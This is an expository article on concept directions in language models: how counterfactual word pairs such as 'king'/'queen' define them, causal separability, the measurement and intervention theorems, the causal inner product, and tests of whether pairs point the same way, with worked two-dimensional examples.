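# Causal separability of concepts and the use of counterfactual pairs to define concept directions

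## What is a concept direction, and how do word pairs define it?

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that represents a contrast, such as male versus female or English versus French. Interpretability researchers use these vectors to read a concept from the model's internal state and to change its output. To find one, they usually start with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", that should differ only in one concept. They subtract the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen", do the same for other pairs, and check whether the differences point in the same direction.

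This procedure assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. This assumption, called causal separability, causes most of the problems with concept directions. The definition of a concept direction is based on a single formula from the last step of a language model.

### Tokens, vectors and the softmax rule

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023 used in much of the early work in this area, has 32,000 tokens. Newer vocabularies differ widely in size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. LLaMA-2 has a token for "queen" but splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess"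 has no single vector and can't be part of a pair.

Two kinds of vector meet at the end of the computation. The model turns the text x that it has read so far into a context embedding λ(x), a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. It also stores an unembedding vector γ(y), of the same length, for each token y. The context embedding is new for every text, while the unembedding vectors stay fixed once training ends. They take up a fair amount of room: OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the input and output tables for tokens at 1.16 billion parameters together. The probability of the next token then follows from the softmax rule:

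P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to give each token a score. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total over the whole vocabulary makes the results sum to one.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector shifts every score by the same amount, so no probability changes. The position of γ("queen") on its own therefore carries no information about the model's behaviour, but the difference between γ("queen") and γ("king") does. The vectors λ and γ belong to separate spaces, even though they have the same number of entries. Multiplying the first entry of every γ by ten and dividing the first entry of every λ by ten also leaves every probability unchanged.

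### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

The idea that a difference between word vectors might carry a meaning predates today's language models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the word vectors from a small recurrent network, an early type of language model, and found that "King − Man + Woman" gave a vector very close to "Queen". They assumed that all word pairs in a given relation differ by the same offset. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and picked the word whose vector made the smallest angle with the result.

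The king and queen example was an illustration, while the main test had 8,000 questions about grammatical forms ("see" is to "saw" as "return" is to what?). The best vectors answered 39.6% correctly overall, with 62.2% for verbs but only 23.9% for adjectives. Random guessing would get far less than 1%, so the regularity was real but far from universal. Later results depended a good deal on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy questions but scored below 30% on a larger benchmark.

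These vectors are now outdated, but researchers have applied the same idea to large language models. The "linear representation hypothesis" is that these models represent high-level concepts as directions in a vector space. Lee and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and others with popularizing the phrase, and count 11 new papers using it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

The term "concept direction" is widely used but has no single settled meaning. Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish three readings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023, published at ICML 2024). On the subspace reading, the difference vectors of all pairs for a concept lie along one line, which is roughly what Mikolov and colleagues had in mind. On the measurement reading, a linear function of the model's state gives the probability that the concept has a certain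 value. On the intervention reading, adding a vector to the state changes the concept without changing other concepts. A single vector is not guaranteed in advance to satisfy all three. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), Yao, Li and Liu go further and argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects.

The measurement reading relies on a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept's value from a model's vectors. In the standard method, a researcher collects many contexts, labels each one (French or not French, say), and fits a vector β and a threshold b so that σ(β·λ + b) matches the labels, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher then treats β as the model's representation of the concept. High accuracy is only limited evidence for this interpretation. *Geometrically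 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers compare it with a control probe trained on random labels. A probe can also detect a concept that the model doesn't use in its predictions. One way to check is to remove the direction and see whether the model's performance changes.

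The intervention reading relies on steering, which means adding a vector, scaled up or down, to the model's internal state while it runs and watching the output. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the text "Long live the", for which the most likely next token was "king", and added a male-to-female vector. At a moderate scale "queen" became the most likely token, and at the largest scale they tried "king" had dropped out of the top five. This is a single illustrative example. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, say that methods of this kind are often brittle and usually weaker than training the model further.

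### The definition by counterfactual pairs

The 2023 paper's contribution is to make the subspace reading exact and derive the others from it. Park and colleagues take a concept to be any factor that one can change in isolation. For example, one can change a text from French to English while keeping its meaning, or change its subject from a man to a woman while keeping its language. The formal definition follows *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that generate images from text. A concept variable W is a hidden factor that the context influences and that in turn influences the output word. For example, "Long live the" makes a monarch likely but leaves the monarch's gender partly open. Here W is that gender, and the output word depends on it.

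For simplicity, W takes two values, in a fixed order. For the concept male⇒female, W = 0 means male and W = 1 means female. The counterfactual outputs Y(0) and Y(1) are the words that would be output if W were 0 or 1, respectively, and everything else stayed the same. For male⇒female, these outputs form pairs such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen").

Park and colleagues also assume that the value of a concept W can be read off the output word with certainty. If the word is "king", then W = 0. A list of word pairs therefore specifies the concept completely, and there is no need to locate W inside the model. The assumption is an idealisation, and it does not fit words that have no gender. Park, Nief and colleagues deal with those words explicitly by sorting the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral words such as "friend", whose probability should not change when gender does.

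With several concepts in play, Park and colleagues also need causal separability, which holds for gender and language because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. The definition of a single direction can do without it. A concept W has a concept direction γ̄_W if, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

The number α may differ from pair to pair, so the difference vectors must be parallel but can have different lengths. This is a weaker condition than the constant offset of 2013. If such a direction exists, it is unique except for its length.

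The definition requires α to be positive so that every pair's difference points the same way, from male to female. If α could be negative, the differences would only have to lie on a common line, and "queen" minus "king" could be some vector v while "woman" minus "man" was −v. A context embedding with a large component along v would then favour "queen" over "king" but "man" over "woman", so neither end of the line could be identified as female. The opposite concept, female⇒male, has the opposite vector.

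No trained model satisfies the definition exactly, and Park and colleagues expect it to hold only approximately. They estimate the direction by averaging the pairs' difference vectors. For male⇒female in LLaMA-2, they average over only 11 pairs, including "actor" and "actress". Other studies measure how well the pairs for each concept line up. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also estimate directions by averaging differences, using three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They report a clean result for male⇒female and a more mixed one for pairs of languages. They call their translation pairs a practical proxy for ideal interventions, and that description fits word pairs in general.

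### Why the log-odds are linear

The measurement reading now follows almost for free. Take a context x and compare the probabilities of "queen" and "king". Their ratio is the odds of "queen" against "king". The logarithm of the ratio is zero when the two are equally likely, positive when "queen" is ahead and negative when "king" is ahead. The softmax rule divides both probabilities by the same total, which therefore cancels:

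log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king)

= λ(x)·[γ(queen) − γ(king)]

= α λ(x)·γ̄_W

The first line is the softmax rule, the second is ordinary algebra, and the third is the definition of a concept direction. That is the whole proof of what Park and colleagues call the measurement theorem. (Their gloss in words speaks of the probability of "king". With the order male⇒female, the formula gives the odds of "queen".)

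An example in two dimensions shows what the theorem promises. Let γ(king) = (1, 3) and γ(queen) = (3, 4), so that the difference vector is (2, 1). Let γ(man) = (0, 1) and γ(woman) = (1, 1.5), with the difference (1, 0.5). The differences are parallel and run the same way, so the concept direction exists and we can take it to be γ̄_W = (2, 1). Then α is 1 for the royal pair and 0.5 for the common one. Here are three contexts:

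| λ(x) | λ(x)·γ̄_W | log-odds, queen against king | "queen", if the word is one of the two | log-odds, woman against man | "woman", if the word is one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.6 | 65% |
| (−0.6, 0.2) | −1.0 | −1.0 | 27% | −0.5 | 38% |
| (−0.5, 2.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.6 | 65% |

The contexts (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, 2.2) are far apart, yet they give identical odds within each pair because the step from one to the other is at right angles to (2, 1). The step does make the royal words more likely. If these four words were the whole vocabulary, "king" and "queen" together would have a probability of 79% in the first context and 99% in the second. The probability of "queen" alone would rise from 61% to 76%, though its odds against "king" would stay the same. Park, Nief and colleagues criticize the earlier work on this point, since differences in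 log-odds can stay fixed while probabilities change considerably. They judge interventions by probabilities instead.

The formula also has no threshold. When λ(x)·γ̄_W is zero, "queen" and "king" are equally likely, and so are the two words in every other pair for the concept, such as "woman" and "man". When it is positive, the female word is more likely in every pair. Taken literally, this means that a context that makes "queen" more likely than "king" must also make "actress" more likely than "actor", whatever the context is about. Lee and colleagues point out that a standard probe learns both its direction and its threshold from labelled examples, a case that this formalisation does not cover.

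γ̄_W comes from the unembedding space, and the theorem uses it to take a reading of λ(x). Adding it to λ(x) as a steering vector is a different operation, even though the two vectors have the same number of entries. The harmless rescaling from earlier, which makes the first entry of every γ ten times larger and the first entry of every λ ten times smaller, shows the difference. The concept direction (2, 1) becomes (20, 1), while a step of (2, 1) in the space of context embeddings becomes (0.2, 1). The two vectors matched only because of an arbitrary choice of units. Yao and colleagues argue more generally that without extra structure, such as a rule for measuring lengths and angles, there is no principled way to turn a probe into a steering vector. Park and colleagues define steering vectors separately, using pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch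 of England,", and propose the causal inner product to convert one kind of vector into the other.

The theorem applies more narrowly than its frequent citation implies, because it concerns only the vector that enters the softmax rule directly, at the model's last layer. The proof does not extend to intermediate layers, which many probing and steering experiments target and where, according to Lee and colleagues, concepts tend to be easiest to read and change. Also, not every concept comes in pairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It is hard to say what the bridge's counterfactual partner would be.

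### In what sense the direction is an ideal probe

Park and colleagues suggest that a direction from counterfactual pairs might count as an ideal probe. Suppose that most of the French text in a collection is about men. A gender probe trained on that collection can guess more accurately by treating French as a sign that the text is about a man. Its fitted vector β will then tend to include a component for language, an off-target concept that the probe should ignore. Park and colleagues argue that the concept direction has no such component because it comes from comparing "queen" with "king", which are both English words, so the correlation between French and men does not affect it.

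Counterfactual pairs are meant to keep probes from relying on features that accompany a concept but are not causally necessary for it, a problem that persists in recent work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary classifier probes with probes that were deliberately given such features as targets. The ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on these features. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) studied deception probes trained on one kind of text and applied to another. Using labels from the new texts, a search found 8 to 15 directions in the training data on which the old probe did nearly as well as one trained on the new texts. The vectors therefore contained the useful information, but ordinary training had mixed it with information that did not carry over.

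I would state the case for the pair-based direction more cautiously than the word "ideal" suggests, and Park and colleagues hedge it too.

They call the direction ideal only "in this sense", meaning that it is unaffected by correlations among the contexts. The pairs still have to isolate gender. If "queen" and "king" also differ in another way, and the other pairs share that difference, the mean difference will include it. The unembedding vectors are also learned from the same lopsided text, so whether they are free of the correlation has to be tested by experiment.

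Unlike many probes, the direction measures the model's preference between two next words, which may not match the subject of the text so far. For example, "She bowed to her father, the" is about a woman, but the next word is more likely to be "king" than "queen". A probe for whether the text is about a woman should therefore disagree with the direction here, even if both are correct.

By 2026 the claim had become more modest. Park, Nief and colleagues write that in general "it is unclear what makes an ideal probe", and they assume in their proofs that a good one is available. Their main theorem requires a probe with no off-target concepts mixed in. They call this requirement stringent and add that nothing guarantees a probe will meet it outside its training data.

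## What does it mean for two concepts to vary independently?

Comparing "king" with "queen" isolates gender only if other concepts, such as language, can stay fixed. Causal separability generalizes this condition. It has two main definitions, one for words and one for images, and some concepts are separable under one but not the other.

### Every combination has an output

Park and colleagues call two concepts W and Z causally separable if the output Y(w, z) is well-defined for every combination of a value w of W and a value z of Z. Two binary concepts have four combinations, and the four outputs form a quadruple. Let W be male⇒female and Z be English⇒French. For monarchs, the quadruple is:

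| | English (Z = 0) | French (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **male (W = 0)** | Y(0, 0) = king | Y(0, 1) = roi |
| **female (W = 1)** | Y(1, 0) = queen | Y(1, 1) = reine |

No cell is empty, so gender can change in either language and language can change for either gender.

Now let W be English⇒French and Z be English⇒Russian. Y(0, 0) is still "king", but Y(1, 1) would have to be both French and Russian. The mixed cells also fail if we read 0 literally as "English", because Y(1, 0) would have to be French since W = 1 and English since Z = 0. If Z = 0 only means "not Russian", Y(1, 0) can be "roi", but Y(1, 1) still has no value. The two concepts are not separable because both are parts of a single concept, language, which has three or more values.

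This condition is weak because it concerns only which outputs exist, and leaves open how often they occur or how a model represents them. Marinov and colleagues instead call two concepts separable if intervening on one doesn't affect the distribution of the other. Two concepts could fill all four cells and still fail that test if changing one made some values of the other more likely. Park and colleagues' definition also requires words to put in the cells, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness lacks such words.

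### The output splits into parts

The older definition comes from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, where the output Y is an image. Wang and colleagues call Y causally separable with respect to W and Z if it splits, in a unique way, into a part Y_W, a part Y_Z and a remainder ξ, with

Y = g(Y_W, Y_Z, ξ)

p(y_W, y_Z, ξ | w, z) = p(y_W | w) · p(y_Z | z) · p(ξ)

In the first line, the function g assembles the image from its parts. It has to be differentiable, and it has to be invertible so that the parts can be recovered from the image. The second line makes the probability of each part depend on only one concept. If W is the style of a painting and Z is its subject, a painter could choose the brushwork without knowing whether the subject is a dog or a cat.

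The product in the second line is what makes vector arithmetic work. Wang and colleagues study diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. At each step the model computes a vector called the score, which gives the change to the image that would make it fit the prompt better. Formally, the score is the gradient of the logarithm of the image's probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score becomes a vector for W plus a vector for Z plus a vector for the rest. Replacing the vector for W then leaves the vector for Z alone. (The prompt itself must not tie the two concepts together, as "a male deer or a female human" would.)

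### Deer and humans

Wang and colleagues use sex and species as an example of concepts that are not causally separable. In a picture of an animal, features such as fur or skin show the species, but no features show the sex across all species. Male deer have antlers, for example, but men don't. A generator therefore can't produce the features for sex without information about the species, so p(y_W | w) in the formula would also have to depend on z.

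In one experiment with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, researchers tried to turn the subject of "a portrait of a nurse" into a man. They subtracted the score for "a doe on the grass" from the score for "a buck on the grass" to find the part of the score that represents sex. They then replaced the nurse score's component along that difference with the corresponding component of the score for "a man". The edit failed to change the nurse's sex. In another experiment in the same study, they defined the sex component with "a man" and "a woman" instead. Setting it halfway between a male and a female nurse produced androgynous nurses, so a human pair gave control over sex in portraits of nurses.

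The deer test is a single example, which Wang and colleagues present as pictures without a success rate. It also shows only that this deer pair gave no usable direction for the nurse. Another way of estimating the direction might have found something that deer and humans share.

Under Park and colleagues' definition, sex and species are separable. The words "buck", "doe", "man" and "woman" fill the four cells:

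| | deer | human |
|---|---|---|
| **male** | buck | man |
| **female** | doe | woman |

The case therefore meets the definition by combinations but not the definition by parts. Some of the disagreement depends on whether the output is a picture or a word. A picture of a buck shows antlers, but a reader can label the word "buck" as "male" and "deer" without the labels interacting. A language model, however, works with the vector for "buck", where sex and species could interact as they do in the picture. If γ("doe") − γ("buck") points in a different direction from γ("woman") − γ("man"), sex has no common direction across the two species, even though the table has a word for every combination. Causal separability in Park and colleagues' sense allows this, and they treat whether a concept has a direction at all as a separate question.

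### Two routes from "king" to "reine"

Suppose that two separable concepts do both have directions. This has a consequence that Park and colleagues don't draw. Write γ̄_W for the gender direction and γ̄_Z for the language direction. By the definition of a concept direction, there are positive numbers a, a′, b and b′ with

γ(queen) − γ(king) = a γ̄_W and γ(reine) − γ(roi) = a′ γ̄_W

γ(roi) − γ(king) = b γ̄_Z and γ(reine) − γ(queen) = b′ γ̄_Z

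There are two ways to get from "king" to "reine". The route through "queen" adds a γ̄_W + b′ γ̄_Z, and the route through "roi" adds b γ̄_Z + a′ γ̄_W. Both end at the same vector, so

(a − a′) γ̄_W = (b − b′) γ̄_Z

If the two directions are not parallel, the only solution is a = a′ and b = b′. The four words then form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides are equal in length as well as parallel.

We can extend Section 1's two-dimensional example to show this. There γ(king) = (1, 3) and γ(queen) = (3, 4), a difference of (2, 1). Let γ(roi) = (1, 5), so that the step from English to French is (0, 2). If "reine" is at (3, 6), gender and language both have a direction. Now suppose the French gender difference is only half as long, which puts "reine" at (2, 5.5). Gender still has a direction, but language doesn't, because the step from "queen" to "reine" is now (−1, 1.5), which isn't parallel to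 (0, 2).

Park and colleagues remark that the scale factor α may differ between the pair "king" and "queen" and the pair "roi" and "reine". It can differ if only gender has a direction, but it must be the same for both pairs if language has one too, as they suppose when they use these four words to illustrate two separable concepts. None of their theorems depends on the remark. The scale factor can still vary between pairs that no such set of four words connects, perhaps "king" and "queen" and "actor" and "actress". The more of these sets there are, the closer the definition comes to the constant offset that Mikolov and colleagues assumed in 2013.

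### A measure of interaction

In a real model, the parallelogram will at best be approximate. The natural measure of how far it fails to close is

Δ = γ(Y(1, 1)) − γ(Y(1, 0)) − γ(Y(0, 1)) + γ(Y(0, 0))

which for the monarchs is γ(reine) − γ(queen) − γ(roi) + γ(king). It is the French gender difference minus the English one. In the example it is zero when "reine" is at (3, 6) and (−1, −0.5) when "reine" is at (2, 5.5). Adding the same vector to all four words leaves Δ unchanged.

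The softmax rule gives Δ a meaning in terms of probabilities:

λ(x)·Δ = log [ P(reine | x) P(king | x) / ( P(queen | x) P(roi | x) ) ]

Statisticians call this quantity a log odds ratio and use it to measure interaction between two binary variables. If Δ is zero, the log odds ratio is zero in every context, so gender and language are independent among the four words. For example, the probability of "reine", given that the word is one of the four, is the probability of a female word times the probability of a French word. Wang and colleagues require the same kind of factorisation of images. For words, then, a full table with two non-parallel directions is enough to get from the weaker definition to something like the stronger one, but a full table alone is not.

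Exact independence limits the predictions a model can make. Suppose a story is about an English king and a French queen, each called by a title in their own language, and the next word must name one of them. A good prediction might be 45% for "king", 45% for "reine" and 5% each for "queen" and "roi". The ratio inside the logarithm is then 81. When Δ is zero the ratio is always 1, so a model with a perfect parallelogram can't make this prediction. Some interaction between the word vectors may therefore be useful rather than an error.

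Park, Nief and colleagues now explicitly assume a factorisation of this kind. They call a next-word distribution concept-factorizable if the probability of each word in a counterfactual pair is the probability of its concept value times the probability of whatever the pair has in common. After "He is my", the probability of "father" would be the probability of "male" times the probability of "parent". The odds must therefore be the same in every pair. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle". This does not hold for the model in section 1's table, which gives "queen" 77% against "king" but "woman" only 65% against "man".

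The main theorem of Park, Nief and colleagues applies the assumption to the starting context and to every context embedding on a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Those embeddings span the space, so the difference vectors of all pairs for the concept must be identical, again as in 2013. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may not always hold in practice.

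### Steering one concept without the other

Park and colleagues also use causal separability to define the steering vector λ̄_W for a concept W. They consider pairs of contexts, with embeddings λ₀ and λ₁, for which moving from λ₀ to λ₁ makes W = 1 more likely and, for every concept Z that is causally separable from W, leaves the distribution of Z given W unchanged. If the differences λ₁ − λ₀ for all such pairs point in the same direction, λ̄_W is that direction.

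They then prove that

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

In the proof, if the next word is one of the quadruple's four words and W = 0, it is either "king" or "roi". By the measurement theorem, the log-odds between these two words are a positive multiple of λ·γ̄_Z, so they stay the same from λ₀ to λ₁ only if (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z = 0. The other inequality follows likewise from the odds of "queen" against "king". Without a word in each cell, there would be no such odds to hold constant. The two conditions also rule out parallel directions for W and Z, as the parallelogram argument requires.

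The intervention theorem takes one more line. Add c λ̄_W to a context embedding λ, where c is any number. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" become

α (λ + c λ̄_W)·γ̄_Z = α λ·γ̄_Z + α c (λ̄_W·γ̄_Z) = α λ·γ̄_Z

so they don't depend on c. The same calculation with γ̄_W in place of γ̄_Z gives log-odds of "queen" against "king" that rise steadily with c.

In the two-dimensional example, the concept directions are γ̄_W = (2, 1) for gender and γ̄_Z = (0, 2) for language. The steering vector for gender must have zero dot product with (0, 2), so it must be a positive multiple of (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to a context raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 and leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged. Adding the gender concept direction (2, 1) instead would change language as well as gender. It would raise the log-odds for gender by 5 and for language by 2, making "roi" about 7.4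 times as likely relative to "king" as before.

Like the measurement theorem, the intervention theorem covers only odds, and the probabilities themselves can still change.

### The causal inner product

With one off-target concept in two dimensions, the steering vector is easy to find by hand. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries, so the same method would need the directions of 4,095 other concepts, all separable from gender. Park and colleagues say that pairs of prompts that meet their definition are also hard to find in practice. They avoid both problems by measuring angles differently.

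The rescaling in section 1 is a special case of multiplying every γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every λ(x) by the inverse transpose of A. This leaves the probabilities unchanged but generally changes the angles between concept directions. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine which angles are correct, and the ordinary inner product has no special status. The length of a nonzero Δ is arbitrary for the same reason, but these transformations can't change whether Δ is zero.

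Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles by a rule. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are at right angles:

⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C = γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z = 0

Here M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. Given such an M, the steering vector is λ̄_W = M γ̄_W, up to its length. Its product with γ̄_Z is zero by the rule, and its product with γ̄_W is positive because it equals the squared length of γ̄_W under M. If the directions of the separable concepts span the space, no other direction meets these conditions.

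To estimate M, Park and colleagues use the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how their entries vary together when one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, each word with equal probability. On the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they show that its inverse gives a causal inner product:

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

Their theorem leaves 4,096 scale factors undetermined, one for each concept in a full set. They set them all to one and say they have no principle for choosing the values. The choice affects the relative lengths of the concept directions but not whether they are at right angles.

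The estimate is exact in the small example if the vocabulary contains only "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", with "reine" at (3, 6). The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25), and its inverse has rows (1.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Multiplying the inverse by the gender direction (2, 1) gives (2, 0), which is parallel to the steering vector found by hand. The estimate is exact because each combination of gender and language occurs once. If "reine" were missing, the same formula would put the gender and language directions at 60 degrees.

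The proof requires as many concepts as there are dimensions, 4,096 for LLaMA-2, with every pair separable and with directions that span the whole space. Park and colleagues examined 27 concepts, not all of them separable from one another. An inner product that puts concept directions at right angles exists for any linearly independent set of directions, so its existence is not evidence of anything. The claim worth testing is that the covariance of the vocabulary, computed without any information about concepts, yields such an inner product.

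### Do the right angles show separability?

In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles under this estimate, and the exceptions often made sense. For example, English⇒French overlapped with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French, but hardly at all with German⇒Spanish. The ordinary inner product also did fairly well, although under it frequent⇒infrequent, a contrast between common and rare synonyms, overlapped heavily with many separable concepts. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product reflected meaning.

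Marinov and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with 31 concepts, 28 of them contrasts between two languages. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were again nearly at right angles. The remaining overlaps tended to depend on how closely related the languages were. Contrasts involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, which fits the German convention of capitalising every noun.

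Near-right angles alone are weak evidence that concepts are causally separable. Lee and colleagues recount a 2024 objection by Golechha and Nandi that even random concepts can come out nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/64, close to the zero of a right angle. Lee and colleagues add that whitening, the change of coordinates that turns the causal inner product into the ordinary one, can make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. Marinov and colleagues accept the point and look instead at which pairs depart from a right angle. That is better evidence that the geometry reflects language, but it doesn't establish that the pairs at right angles are separable.

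Results conflict on how useful the causal inner product is. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few active features out of many, produced no coherent features when trained on unembedding vectors without whitening. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), by contrast, compared words' positions along feature directions with people's ratings of the same words. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and whitening lowered them. The paper attributes this to human judgements drawing on the overlap between features, which whitening removes. The cosines between feature directions correlated at 0.76 with the corresponding associations in the human survey. The overlap is therefore worth keeping to reproduce human associations, but a researcher who wants to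 change a single concept has reason to remove it.

*Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whether the causal geometry helps align representation spaces between languages. Across 17 models and four language pairs, directions derived from the covariance matrix gave no measurable improvement over a randomised control. The study did find that concept vectors in the models' activations lie mainly along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary little. Park and colleagues' formula for the steering vector also favours these directions, because multiplying by the inverse covariance enlarges a vector's components along them.

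## Do the word pairs for one concept point in the same direction?

A concept has a direction only if the difference vectors of all its pairs are parallel. The theorems on measurement, steering and right angles assume this, but no trained model satisfies it exactly. Researchers have used various tests to see how close models come, and some are much stricter than others.

### The mean difference and the leave-one-out test

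Park and colleagues estimate the direction of a concept W by its mean difference. For n counterfactual pairs, each with the words yᵢ(0) and yᵢ(1), this is

γ̃_W = (1/n) Σᵢ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

They then scale the result to length one under the causal inner product. To check whether the pairs point in the same direction, they leave out one pair, such as "king" and "queen", average the difference vectors of the rest, and project the left-out pair's difference vector onto that average. They repeat this for every pair. Keeping the pair in would make the check partly circular, because any vector resembles an average that includes it. As a baseline, they project the difference vectors of 100,000 random word pairs onto the concept direction.

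They ran the test on LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, with 27 concepts and 641 pairs in all:

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Examples | Pairs per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| verb forms and words made from verbs | 10 | accept, accepts; begin, beginner | 6 to 47 |
| adjective forms | 4 | able, unable; bad, worse | 5 to 19 |
| plural nouns | 1 | album, albums | 63 |
| possessive pronouns | 1 | he, his | 4 |
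| capitalisation | 1 | always, Always | 34 |
| meaning (size, colour, part, capital city, gender) | 5 | brief, long; actor, actress | 11 to 21 |
| word frequency | 1 | bad, terrible | 32 |
| language | 4 | April, avril | 22 to 46 |

Most of the pairs come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), a 2016 collection of related words. ChatGPT-4 wrote the pairs for eight of the concepts, including all four language concepts.

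For 26 of the 27 concepts, the left-out pairs lay further along the concept direction than random pairs did. The main text lists thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", as the only exception, but the appendix refers less definitely to "some concepts, such as" thing⇒part, that have no such direction. Park and colleagues judge this from histograms and set no formal threshold, so a borderline concept could be classified either way.

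To pass this test, a left-out pair only has to do better than random word pairs, which is a much weaker requirement than being parallel (a cosine of 1). The histograms also show projections, which are the cosine multiplied by the length of the difference vector, so readers can't get the angles from them.

### How noisy pairs can give a good average

Suppose each difference vector for a concept is the sum of a vector u of length 1, shared by all pairs, and a noise vector of length 2, different for each pair. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to u, so the dot product of two difference vectors is about 1, all of it from u. Each difference vector has length about √(1 + 4) = √5, so the cosine between two of them is about 1/5, or 0.2. This corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the vectors point in quite different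 directions even though they share u.

Now average 11 such pairs, the number that Park and colleagues had for male⇒female. The shared part is still u, but the noise vectors partly cancel, and their average has length 2/√11, or about 0.6. The cosine between the mean difference and u is

1/√(1 + 4/11) ≈ 0.86

which is an angle of about 31 degrees. The average is a decent estimate of u even though no single pair is. The same calculation for other numbers of pairs gives:

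| Pairs | Mean difference against u | Left-out pair against the mean of the others | Pair against a mean that includes it | Pair against a mean that includes it, if the pairs share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 63 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

The last column shows why Park and colleagues leave the pair out. With only four pairs, as for possessive pronouns, the cosine would be 0.5 even if the pairs had nothing in common. Leaving the pair out would bring the cosine close to zero in that case.

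The measurement theorem can fail for individual pairs even when their average is a good estimate of the concept direction. In the example, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x)·u plus the dot product of λ(x) with that pair's noise. If the context embeddings vary equally in all directions, u accounts for a fifth of the variance in these log-odds, and the log-odds for two pairs have a correlation of 0.2 across contexts. If the log-odds also follow a normal distribution around zero, "queen" is more likely than "king" in the same contexts where "actress" is more likely than "actor" only slightly more often than chance would predict. The two comparisons agree in about 56% of contexts, against 50% by chance. They would agree in every context if the pairs were exactly parallel.

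The average can still separate whole texts well. Park and colleagues tested the French⇒Spanish direction, computed from 35 word pairs, on 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. As the theorem predicts, the dot product of the direction with the context embedding was negative for French and positive for Spanish, so no threshold had to be fitted. The male⇒female direction did not distinguish the two languages. This is an easy contrast, since the next word of a Spanish passage is almost always Spanish, but they computed the direction without using the passages.

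Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair, so the vector u contains everything the pairs have in common, including any confound. A leave-one-out test cannot separate the concept from such a confound.

### What the analogy tests rewarded

Researchers had already spent years on a similar problem with word2vec and other word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. These vectors are now of historical interest, but the mistakes made in testing them are easy to repeat. The standard evidence that word pairs share a direction was the analogy test of Mikolov and colleagues, which uses vector arithmetic to answer questions such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?"

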